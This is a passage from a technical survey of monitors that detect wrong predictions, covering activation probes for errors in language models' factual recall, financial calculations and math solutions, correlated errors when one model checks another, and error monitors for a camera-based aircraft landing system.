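Cheang and colleagues admit that part of their evidence is circular. They sorted the errors by how much the output changed when they blocked attention from the person's name, so that attention was bound to matter more for associated errors. As independent support, they cite two further experiments, in which corrupting the activations at the name or at the last token also strongly changed the output for both correct answers and associated errors. But this support is only partly independent, because an answer that changes when the model cannot read the name is likely to change when the name's activations are corrupted too.

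The circularity matters less when comparing associated errors with correct answers, which is the comparison a monitor has to make. Both kinds of answer depend on the person's name, but their activations could still differ along some other direction. The probes were trained to find such a direction and detected only a weak signal.

Even that signal may come partly from how the answers were sorted. An error counts as associated only if blocking attention changes it more than it changes the average correct answer, and many correct answers change less than that average. If half of the correct answers fall below the average and the other half change as much as the associated errors, ranking answers by the size of the change would give an AUROC of 0.75 without using any information about truth. A probe that partly detects how strongly an answer depends on the name could reach 0.69 in the same way.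 A fairer test would compare associated errors with correct answers that depend just as strongly on the name.

Both models are small by current standards, and LLaMA answered only 29% of the questions correctly. A larger model would probably make fewer unassociated errors, because it would have learned something about more people. Associated errors could then make up a larger share of the total, but the study does not test this.

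Limited storage may be enough to produce this type of confusion. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes small networks trained on more facts than they could store. Between 78% and 84% of their errors gave a fact about the right subject but for the wrong relation, such as a birthplace when asked for a workplace. One such network split the probability almost evenly between the correct answer and other facts about the same subject. In LLaMA's associated errors, by contrast, the probability of the answer token was no lower than for correct answers.

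### Confident errors on financial questions

Probes have done better on confident errors in calculation. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters excerpts from company filings and asked questions such as how much a figure had changed between two years. The models had to find the right numbers and calculate the answer. Wang then had each model answer each question eight more times with some randomness, and called the original answer confident if all eight matched it.

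On FinQA, the larger of two sets of questions, between 15% and 23% of confident answers were wrong. The probe was a logistic regression on activations two thirds of the way through the network, averaged over the tokens of the model's response. Another version read the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Wang compared both with signals from the output, such as token probabilities and the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true. These are the AUROCs among confident FinQA answers:

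| Model | Best output signal | Probe before the response | Probe on the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

Across both sets of questions, the probes on the response scored 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best output signal. On the smaller set, TAT-QA, only 44 to 74 confident answers per model were wrong, and for two of the three models the difference could be due to chance.

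Some of the probes' success comes from superficial features of the text. Wang trained the same kind of probe on the activations of an untrained network with random weights, and the probe still reached 0.625. That test used a smaller sample and included answers that were not confident, but it suggests a baseline of about 0.63 rather than 0.5. Against that baseline, the probes gained between 0.08 and 0.14 on FinQA.

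The probe would help reviewers without replacing them. Of 1,000 confident FinQA answers from Qwen3-8B, about 230 would be wrong. A reviewer who checked the 300 answers that the probe ranked as most suspect would find about 135 of those errors and 165 correct answers.

A probe trained on one set of questions also worked poorly on the other. Its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, which typically left it below the AUROC of the output signals. Engineers would therefore have to train a new probe for each task.

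The probe that read only the question did nearly as well as the one that read the response, so much of what the response probe detected must have been present before the model started to answer. The response probe may have learned which questions are hard for the model, which is useful for a monitor but different from recognising a wrong answer.

### Error signals in mathematical reasoning

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had models solve mathematical problems step by step. For Qwen2.5-3B, a linear probe on the activations at the end of a solution predicted whether it was wrong with an AUROC of about 0.95. When asked, the model rated its confidence at an average of 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones.

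After the first step, a probe on the activations already scored 0.79, while a classifier that used only word counts from that step scored 0.59. A stronger text classifier might narrow the gap.

Results on new problems were weaker for most of the other models tested:

| Model | Cross-validation on 100 problems | 200 new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.953 | 0.956 |
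| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.884 | 0.852 |

The highest score, 0.977 for a model with 72 billion parameters, comes from cross-validation alone. That model solved only 33% of the problems, while the 3-billion-parameter model solved 53%. Some of the larger model's solutions may have failed for a simple reason that a probe could easily detect, such as being cut off before the answer.

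Yuan and colleagues compared correct and wrong attempts at the same problem to separate the effect of wrong reasoning from that of problem difficulty. In four models, the probe's average score was 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations higher for wrong attempts. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.69. For the DeepSeek model, correct attempts scored higher on average, but only 14 problems had both correct and wrong attempts.

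This explains why the probe was little help in choosing between attempts at the same problem. When Qwen2.5-7B made 12 attempts at each problem, picking the one the probe rated best gave the right answer 70% of the time, compared with 72% for a random pick and 75% for the most common answer. A probe that mainly detects difficulty can still be useful in a monitor that selects which problems to check.

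*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, from October 2026, examines which failures a hidden-state probe misses. The researchers restarted two Qwen3 models from successive points in each failed solution and counted how often the new continuations succeeded. In some cases, the model could not solve the problem even from the start. In others, it could have succeeded until one step ruined the solution. The rest were near misses, in which the model could still have succeeded from every point tested.

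A wrong solution counts as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being correct. With the larger model, which has 8 billion parameters, the probe missed 81% of the solutions ruined by one step and 47% of the near misses. It missed wrong solutions to problems that were out of reach about as often as solutions ruined by one step.

The probe's AUROC for wrong answers was 0.81. A classifier using 11 features of the visible text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model went back to check its work, scored 0.77. The activations therefore added only a little information beyond the text.

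A probe trained differently, with targets that included the continuations' success rates, tended to rank ruined solutions as more suspect than near misses, whereas the original probe did the reverse. The 81% is therefore a result for one probe, and the activations may contain more information than it reflects.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026), the researchers planted errors by replacing an intermediate result in a chain of arithmetic with a wrong number and letting the model continue. In five models, a probe detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98, but it predicted whether the final answer would be wrong with an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.53. The researchers trained the probe only to recognise planted errors, so one trained to predict wrong final answers might do better.

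### Errors shared by two models

These probes all learned from labelled outcomes, so none of them tests the atypicality assumption. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, November 2026) tests it directly by comparing a trained detector with a score for unusual activations on the same errors. The study covers 15 models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters.

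It concerns systems in which one model checks another. If both accept the same false claim, their agreement hides the error. Gorbett and colleagues gave pairs of models true and false claims and used a linear probe on each model's activations to classify every claim as true or false. The errors are therefore the probes' errors, and the models' own answers may be different. If the two probes accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

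share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two probes wrongly accepted 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.28 between their errors, the average for one type of probe in the study, this would rise to 2.3%. Probes of this type had higher error rates in the experiments, and both probes in a pair accepted 9.1% of the false claims on average. The rate was only slightly lower for models from different developers (8.9%) than for models of the same family (9.8%).

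Gorbett and colleagues then looked only at the claims that both probes had accepted and tried to pick out the false ones. As at run time, all of these claims share one predicted label. They tested two ways of fitting the underlying probes. A mass-mean probe uses the direction from the average activations of false claims to those of true ones, while a logistic probe adjusts its weights to separate the two groups. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting shared errors:

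| Score | Mass-mean probes | Logistic probes |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on labelled shared errors | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Closeness to the probes' boundary between true and false | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the accepted claims | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The distance score came last for both types of probe. It needs no labels beyond those used to fit the probes, but neither does closeness to the boundary, the counterpart of softmax confidence here. This ranking of the scores matches most of the results for image classifiers.

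The scores behind these averages vary widely between sets of claims. On Geometry of Truth, a set of short statements such as "Fifty-one is larger than fifty-two", distance scored 0.89 with mass-mean probes and 0.87 with logistic ones. On BoolQ, where each claim combines a passage with a yes-or-no question, it scored 0.50 and 0.53.

This could reflect the same contrast between separated and overlapping classes as in the two-class example. When statements about companies are excluded, fewer than 3% of the Geometry of Truth claims that both probes accepted were false, compared with 5% to 22% on BoolQ and two other sets. Errors that rare may lie in a gap between the classes. But Geometry of Truth mixes statements about cities, numbers, Spanish words and companies. If most of the errors come from one topic, the distance score may partly detect the topic, and the study does not check this for that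 score.

When Gorbett and colleagues trained the detector on four sets of claims and tested it on a fifth, its AUROC fell to about 0.65. Logistic probes trained only to tell true claims from false ones ranked the mass-mean probes' errors most accurately, with an AUROC of 0.90. The same activations supported the right answer, so many of these errors must have come from the mass-mean probes using a poor direction, like the image classifier's errors in the head.

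Other work on language models also finds that unusual activations reveal some kinds of error much better than others. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that a measure computed from hidden states detected irrelevant answers with an AUROC of 0.94, and one based on attention with 0.96. For the most severe factual errors, the best measure scored 0.92 in mathematics, 0.75 in history and 0.65 in counting. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recommends reading distance scores as signs of how familiar an input is rather than as confidence in the answer.

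*Hallucination as an Anomaly* (2026) combines the two approaches. It trains a small network on pairs of correct and wrong answers to transform the activations so that wrong answers land where correct ones are rare. Because the network learns this separation from labelled examples, success would not show that the wrong answers' original activations were unusual.

### Whether the results conflict

Most of these results are compatible because they concern different errors. Cheang and colleagues studied single facts recalled from memory, Wang studied calculations from a document the model could read, and Yuan and colleagues studied long mathematical solutions. Wang also selected confident answers by whether the model repeated them, not by what they depended on, so a confident answer in Wang's sense is not the same as an associated one.

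Wang's breakdown of confident errors on FinQA allows a closer comparison. In a selection error, the model overlooks at least one of the numbers it needs, for example because it reads the figure for the wrong year. This is the nearest equivalent to naming the wrong city for Obama. In a computation error, the model has the right numbers but combines them wrongly. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the three models, where the output score combines all the output signals:

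| Type of confident error | Probe | Combined output score |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 0.70–0.74 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Wrong sign | 0.74–0.81 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Selection | 0.66–0.76 | 0.57–0.69 |

The probe beat the output score by 0.17 to 0.20 on computation errors but by only 0.04 to 0.09 on selection errors. This partly agrees with Cheang and colleagues, since activations added less when the model picked the wrong fact. However, the gap narrowed mainly because the output score did better on selection errors, which the probe detected about as well as computation errors.

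Difficulty could explain much of the remaining contrast. A probe that detects hard questions will do well on a mix of easy and hard calculations. It will also detect unassociated errors, which mostly concern people the model has learned little about, but it will do poorly on associated errors, because the model also gives many correct answers about the well-known people they concern. The results for Wang's probe before the response and for repeated attempts at the same problem fit this explanation, but none of the studies tests it across all these kinds of error.

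Findings conflict more on how much information activations add to the model's output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested models on whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "yes" all 1,200 times, although half of the conclusions were invalid. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. But the difference between the model's logits for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.887, and moving the threshold on that difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the logit difference.

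Wang found a lead of 0.13 to 0.15 for models of about that size. Differences between the tasks could explain this. When the answer is one word, the difference between two logits is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations and summarises the whole decision. When the model writes out a calculation, each token's probability mostly reflects how predictable that token is given the previous ones, so many confident tokens can follow a wrong step. Wang also kept only answers the model repeated every time, which removed many of the errors that output signals detect best.

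Villuri and colleagues found that when a 4-billion-parameter model wrote its own conclusions, ten visible features, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness better than a probe did (AUROC 0.947 against 0.818). Wang did not compare the probes with a classifier that reads the written response, so part of their advantage on financial questions might come from information that is also in the text.

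## Choosing and testing a monitor: the case of vision-based aircraft landing

A camera-based landing system uses the runway's position in each image to work out where the aircraft is. An undetected error could put the aircraft in the wrong place, while frequent false alarms would make the system useless. Two studies from 2026 tested monitors for this task. Only one counted errors on ordinary images, and in that study a monitor that read activations missed four fifths of those errors.

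### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues used YOLOv5-n, a small network that can run in real time and draws a box around each runway it finds. They tuned it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. Each test image has one runway, and the detector is wrong about the image if it misses the runway or draws a box that doesn't match it closely.

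They built one monitor for each of three kinds of problem. A flight-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and tilt are within the system's design range, such as at most 3 nautical miles from the runway. An image monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges to detect pictures unlike the training data. The activation monitor is meant to catch the detector's mistakes. It is a box monitor, following the design of Henzinger and colleagues, and is built only from the logits of correct detections.

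The published rates give these counts per 1,000 ordinary test images, of which the detector gets 202 wrong:

| Monitor | Caught errors | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight conditions | 46 | 159 | 22% |
| Image properties | 41 | 150 | 21% |
| Activations | 40 | 66 | 38% |
| All three | 97 | 311 | 24% |

Random alarms would be correct 20% of the time, so the flight-conditions and image monitors hardly beat chance. The detector was wrong on 22% of the images outside its intended flight conditions and 20% of those inside, so knowing whether an image was outside those conditions barely helped predict errors. Together the three monitors caught 97 errors, nearly the sum of their separate counts, which is why Dario and colleagues call them complementary. But three monitors with the same catch rates and unrelated alarms would catch slightly more, about 102.

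The activation monitor does better than chance but misses 162 of the 202 errors. Some of these probably have logits like those of correct detections. In other cases there may be no logits to check, because the monitor reads them from the boxes the detector draws. The detector found 78.1% of the runways, and 86.9% of its boxes were right. That makes about 484 missed runways but only 260 wrong boxes, so in at least 224 images it drew no box at all. (These figures imply a slightly higher error rate than the reported 20.2%.)

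The paper does not explain how the monitor treats an image without a box, but the results on damaged images suggest that it fails to flag many of them. Under the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of the images, and the monitor flagged 46% of the correct predictions but only 6% of the errors. A simple rule that flags every image without a box could catch these cases, since an aircraft on its final approach should have a runway in view.

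The image monitor looks much better on damaged images, but partly because it rejects so many. It rejected every image in five of the 15 combinations of damage and strength, including a medium blur under which the detector was still right 58% of the time. Dario and colleagues accept losing usable images in rare conditions, but conclude that their monitors reject too many of them for a safety-critical system.

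### Checking that runway features are present

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) propose checking whether the features a landing network relies on are present. Their network receives a cropped image that already contains the runway and locates the runway's four corners. An error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres.

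The network divides the crop into 256 patches and computes 384 activations for each. Valentin and colleagues approximate each patch's activations with a combination of eight patterns, called atoms, from a learned set of 512. Their images come from four visually different sources, including a flight simulator and Bing Maps. They split the atoms in half by how much each atom's frequency varies between sources. They call the half that varies less "content", since these atoms tend to respond to things like runway edges and markings. They call the other half "style", and these tend to respond to things like colours and textures.

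At run time, the check records which atoms are active in the parts of the crop that the network used, and computes

P(usable) = σ(b + Σ β_j a_j), with b ≤ 0 and every β_j ≥ 0

Here a_j is 1 if atom j is active and 0 otherwise, and σ turns the sum into a probability. An active atom can only raise this probability, which is at most one half when no atoms are active. One version used only 34 atoms, 78% of them content atoms, and reached an AUROC of 0.96.

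That AUROC measures how well the check distinguishes crops that contain the runway from crops that leave out all four corners. It does not measure how well the check finds misplaced corners. In half of the crops with a runway, the network's average error was above 1.9 pixels, and the test counted all of these crops as usable.

The check could therefore miss a corner placed several pixels off while the features for the runway's edges and markings are all active. It could also miss a network that locates the wrong one of two parallel runways, because both have normal runway features. About 64% of the images come from airports with parallel runways, and the network needs a coloured mark in the image to identify the right one. A network that relies on content can also be less accurate than another that does so to a similar degree. One trained from scratch placed 80% of its weight on content atoms,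 compared with 82% for the main network, but its median error was 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9.

The AUROC may also be lower at new airports. Dario and colleagues kept all images of a runway in the same part of their training data, because images of the same runway are very similar. Valentin and colleagues describe no such separation for the crops they used to train and test the check.

### Wrong predictions as the target

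Valentin and colleagues call an input without the expected features "out-of-model-scope". Guérin and colleagues had already defined the term by whether the prediction is wrong. If f(x) is the network's label for input x and Ω(x) is the true label, the model's scope is

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

The ideal monitor raises an alarm for exactly the inputs outside D_f, whereas an ideal detector of unusual inputs raises one for everything outside the training distribution. Retraining the network changes D_f but not that distribution, so engineers need to test the monitor again after retraining.

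Guérin and colleagues mixed ordinary test images with images from unknown classes, altered images or adversarial ones. They simulated a perfect detector of unusual inputs by flagging every added image and no ordinary ones. Even when the added images came from unknown classes, so that every prediction on them was wrong, the detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most experiments. All the errors it missed were on ordinary images.

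They then compared six real monitors in 54 such experiments, once on detecting the added images and once on detecting wrong predictions. The ranking changed with the target. The box monitor caught the largest share of wrong predictions but did not lead at detecting the added images. The benefits of ReAct, which limits unusually high activations before computing a score, were also clearer when the target was errors. Engineers who choose a monitor by its results on foreign images could therefore reject the one that catches the most mistakes. The box monitor is not necessarily the best choice overall, though, because it may also raise more false alarms.

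The same experiments support the early monitors' practice of leaving misclassified training images out of the record. With those images left out, the box monitor caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, and about 68% of its alarms were correct either way.

### Ordinary errors in the test data

Even a test that counts wrong predictions can hide how well the monitor catches errors on ordinary images if foreign images outnumber those errors. Engineers should therefore report results for ordinary, altered and foreign images separately. They should also break down the errors on ordinary images by predicted class, because the monitor has to distinguish correct from incorrect predictions of the same class.

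An overall figure can hide errors concentrated in one class, as an example from Kalita and Singh shows. They trained classifiers on retinal scans, of which 47% were normal and only 8% showed drusen, deposits under the retina. The 1,000 test scans were divided equally among four classes. One network recognised only 12% of the drusen cases and mislabelled about 220 of the 250. These errors were as stable under small changes to the image as other predictions, so a monitor that checks for unstable labels would not distinguish them. A breakdown by predicted class would show them as false positives of the more common classes.

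In such a case, correcting the classifier can help more than adding a monitor. Kalita and Singh added ln(share in use / share in training) to each class's logit. This raised the logit for drusen by 1.14 and lowered the one for normal scans by 0.64. Across their models, average recognition of drusen rose from 14% to 53%. The correction requires knowing or estimating how common each class is in use.

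Evaluating a monitor separately for each class requires many test images. A classifier with ten classes and 95% accuracy makes 500 errors on 10,000 images, or about 50 per predicted class. If a monitor catches 40 of those 50, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from 66% to 90%.

### How often an alarm is right

The landing detector is wrong on a fifth of its images, but a system ready for use should make far fewer errors. This changes what an alarm means. If a share e of predictions is wrong, and a monitor catches a share r of the errors and raises false alarms on a share f of the correct predictions, then

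share of alarms that are correct = r e / (r e + f (1 − e))

Suppose 1% of predictions are wrong, and the monitor catches 80% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Out of 10,000 predictions, it flags 80 of the 100 errors and 990 of the 9,900 correct predictions, so only about 7% of its alarms flag real errors. To raise that to half, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.8%. The monitor is still useful if rejecting a prediction does little harm, because the error rate among the accepted predictions falls from 1% to 0.22%.

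The activation monitor for landing catches 20% of the detector's errors and has a false-alarm rate of 8%. If the detector were wrong only 1% of the time and these rates stayed the same, about 2% of the monitor's alarms would be correct.

### Thresholds for unknown threats

Engineers have to set a monitor's alarm threshold before they know what will go wrong. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) compares thresholds set on four different sets of images, for 24 monitors and nine threats, such as unknown classes, blurred images and adversarial attacks. One set contains only ordinary images. The other three also include examples of the threat that the monitor will later face, of the eight other threats, or of all nine.

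The choice also depends on what the threshold should optimise. A common measure is F1, which combines the share of errors caught (recall) with the share of alarms that are correct (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 can reward a monitor for rejecting everything. If 80% of the images used to set the threshold are errors, flagging all of them gives an F1 of 0.89. A monitor that catches 80% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 10% gets only 0.88. In the study, 116 of 864 thresholds chosen with F1 rejected every test image. Duplicating images from the rarer group reduced the problem. The alternative was the g-mean:

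g-mean = √(share of errors caught × share of correct predictions accepted)

Rejecting everything gives a g-mean of 0, while the monitor in this example scores 0.85.

Thresholds worked best when engineers knew the threat in advance. When they didn't, optimising the g-mean on ordinary images alone worked better than adding a mixture of threats, even if the mixture included the right one. In one example, the mixture spread out the scores of both errors and correct predictions, so the best threshold for the mixture suited no single threat. The popular rule of setting the threshold to accept 95% of correct predictions also gave worse F1 and g-mean than optimising the g-mean directly.

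The g-mean does not account for how rare errors are. A monitor that catches 80% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 10% scores 0.85, while one that catches 50% at 1% scores 0.70. But if 1% of predictions are wrong, the first raises 990 false alarms per 10,000 predictions and the second raises 99. If engineers can estimate how harmful errors and rejections are, Chow's rule is a better way to set the threshold. If they have a maximum acceptable error rate, they can use a certified threshold, as in *ShiftGuard*.

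### Using two scores

A system can use one score to detect foreign images and another to detect ordinary errors, and accept a prediction only if it passes both thresholds. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) tests this by combining softmax confidence with various scores for foreign images. Here F1 combines the share of accepted predictions that are right with the share of images from known classes that the system accepts and labels correctly. The table gives F1 in percent for confidence alone and for the best pair of scores, with foreign images that are either similar to the known classes or very different from them:

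| Classifier | Foreign images | Confidence alone | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Similar | 67.42 | 67.67 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Very different | 57.03 | 59.16 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Similar | 70.55 | 70.70 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | Very different | 79.05 | 79.60 |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | Similar | 75.42 | 76.82 |
| DINOv3, ImageNet | Very different | 84.38 | 85.33 |

When the foreign images are similar to the known ones, the extra score adds almost nothing for the first two classifiers, but it adds 1.4 points for the larger DINOv3 network. All the gains are somewhat overstated, because the thresholds were chosen to give the best results on the test images themselves. Under this method, a pair of scores can't do worse than confidence alone, because the second threshold can be set to let every image through.

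One experiment set the thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the foreign images, then tested them on handwritten digits. The pair of scores reached an F1 of 26.0, compared with 24.9 for the better single score. With thresholds chosen on the test images, the pair would have reached 31.9. Changing the foreign images therefore lowered F1 by 5.9 points, about five times the 1.1 points gained by adding the second score.

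### Altered copies of the image

A monitor can also use information from outside the feature vector, such as how the network responds to slightly altered copies of the image. Kalita and Singh found this method less accurate than softmax confidence on ordinary images. They prove that these responses can add information only if they differ between correct and wrong predictions with the same logits.

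This happens when something has distorted the confidence, such as image noise. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, checking how the prediction responded to a slight blur detected errors with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the gap between the two largest logits. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if the prediction then changes, the noise probably caused it. But engineers need to know in advance that noise is the problem. When Kalita and Singh trained a combination of consistency and confidence on other kinds of damage, consistency improved the AUROC on noisy images by only 0.002. When the training data included other types of noise, consistency improved it by 0.067.

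Consistency also helped detect images altered by a weak adversarial attack, separating them from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. Its AUROC fell to 0.09 against a stronger attack designed to keep the label stable, although only 6% of those attacks changed the classifier's prediction.

For ordinary errors, averaging the confidence over altered copies of an image works better than checking whether the copies agree. With flipped and slightly shifted copies, averaging raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939 on 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, but it made no difference on another 13 networks. Each copy requires another run of the classifier.

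### Agreement with another model's features

A separately trained model may have learned features that the classifier lacks. *Great Models Think Alike* (Deng, Xiong and Hooi, 2023) compares the two models by the training images that each places closest to the new image. Comparing their feature vectors directly would not work, because the models may use different numbers of activations and arrange them differently.

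They take the k training images nearest to the new image in the classifier's feature space and find each one's rank in the other model's list of nearest images. The agreement score is

Σ 1/log(rank_i + 1) / Σ 1/log(i + 1), with both sums over i = 1 to k

Suppose a classifier labels a photo of a dog from behind as "cat", and the two training images nearest to the photo are cats. If the other model also ranks those two cats first and second, the score is 1. If it places dogs closer and ranks the cats 50th and 100th, the score is 0.20.

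Deng and colleagues found that predictions with higher agreement were more often correct. They then adjusted confidence by dividing the logits by a number that depends on the agreement score. For example, if there are two classes and their logits differ by 3, the confidence is 0.95, and dividing the logits by 2 lowers it to 0.82 without changing the predicted label. With CLIP as the second model, the adjusted confidence detected errors better than softmax confidence on ordinary images from several datasets, including ImageNet.

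A monitor that uses a second model can perform better than the limit for monitors that read only the classifier's feature vector. It will help most when the classifier has missed a feature that the second model learned. It cannot determine which digit the writer of an ambiguous 4 or 9 meant, and it will miss errors that both models make, which the study of shared errors in language models found to be common. Pre-trained models that classified the images better on their own also tended to be more useful for detecting errors, so engineers should check whether replacing the classifier would be simpler.

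The method needs labelled images to fit the adjustment and stored features from both models for the training images. It also has to run the second model on every new image, and on an aircraft that model could need far more computing power than the small runway detector it checks.
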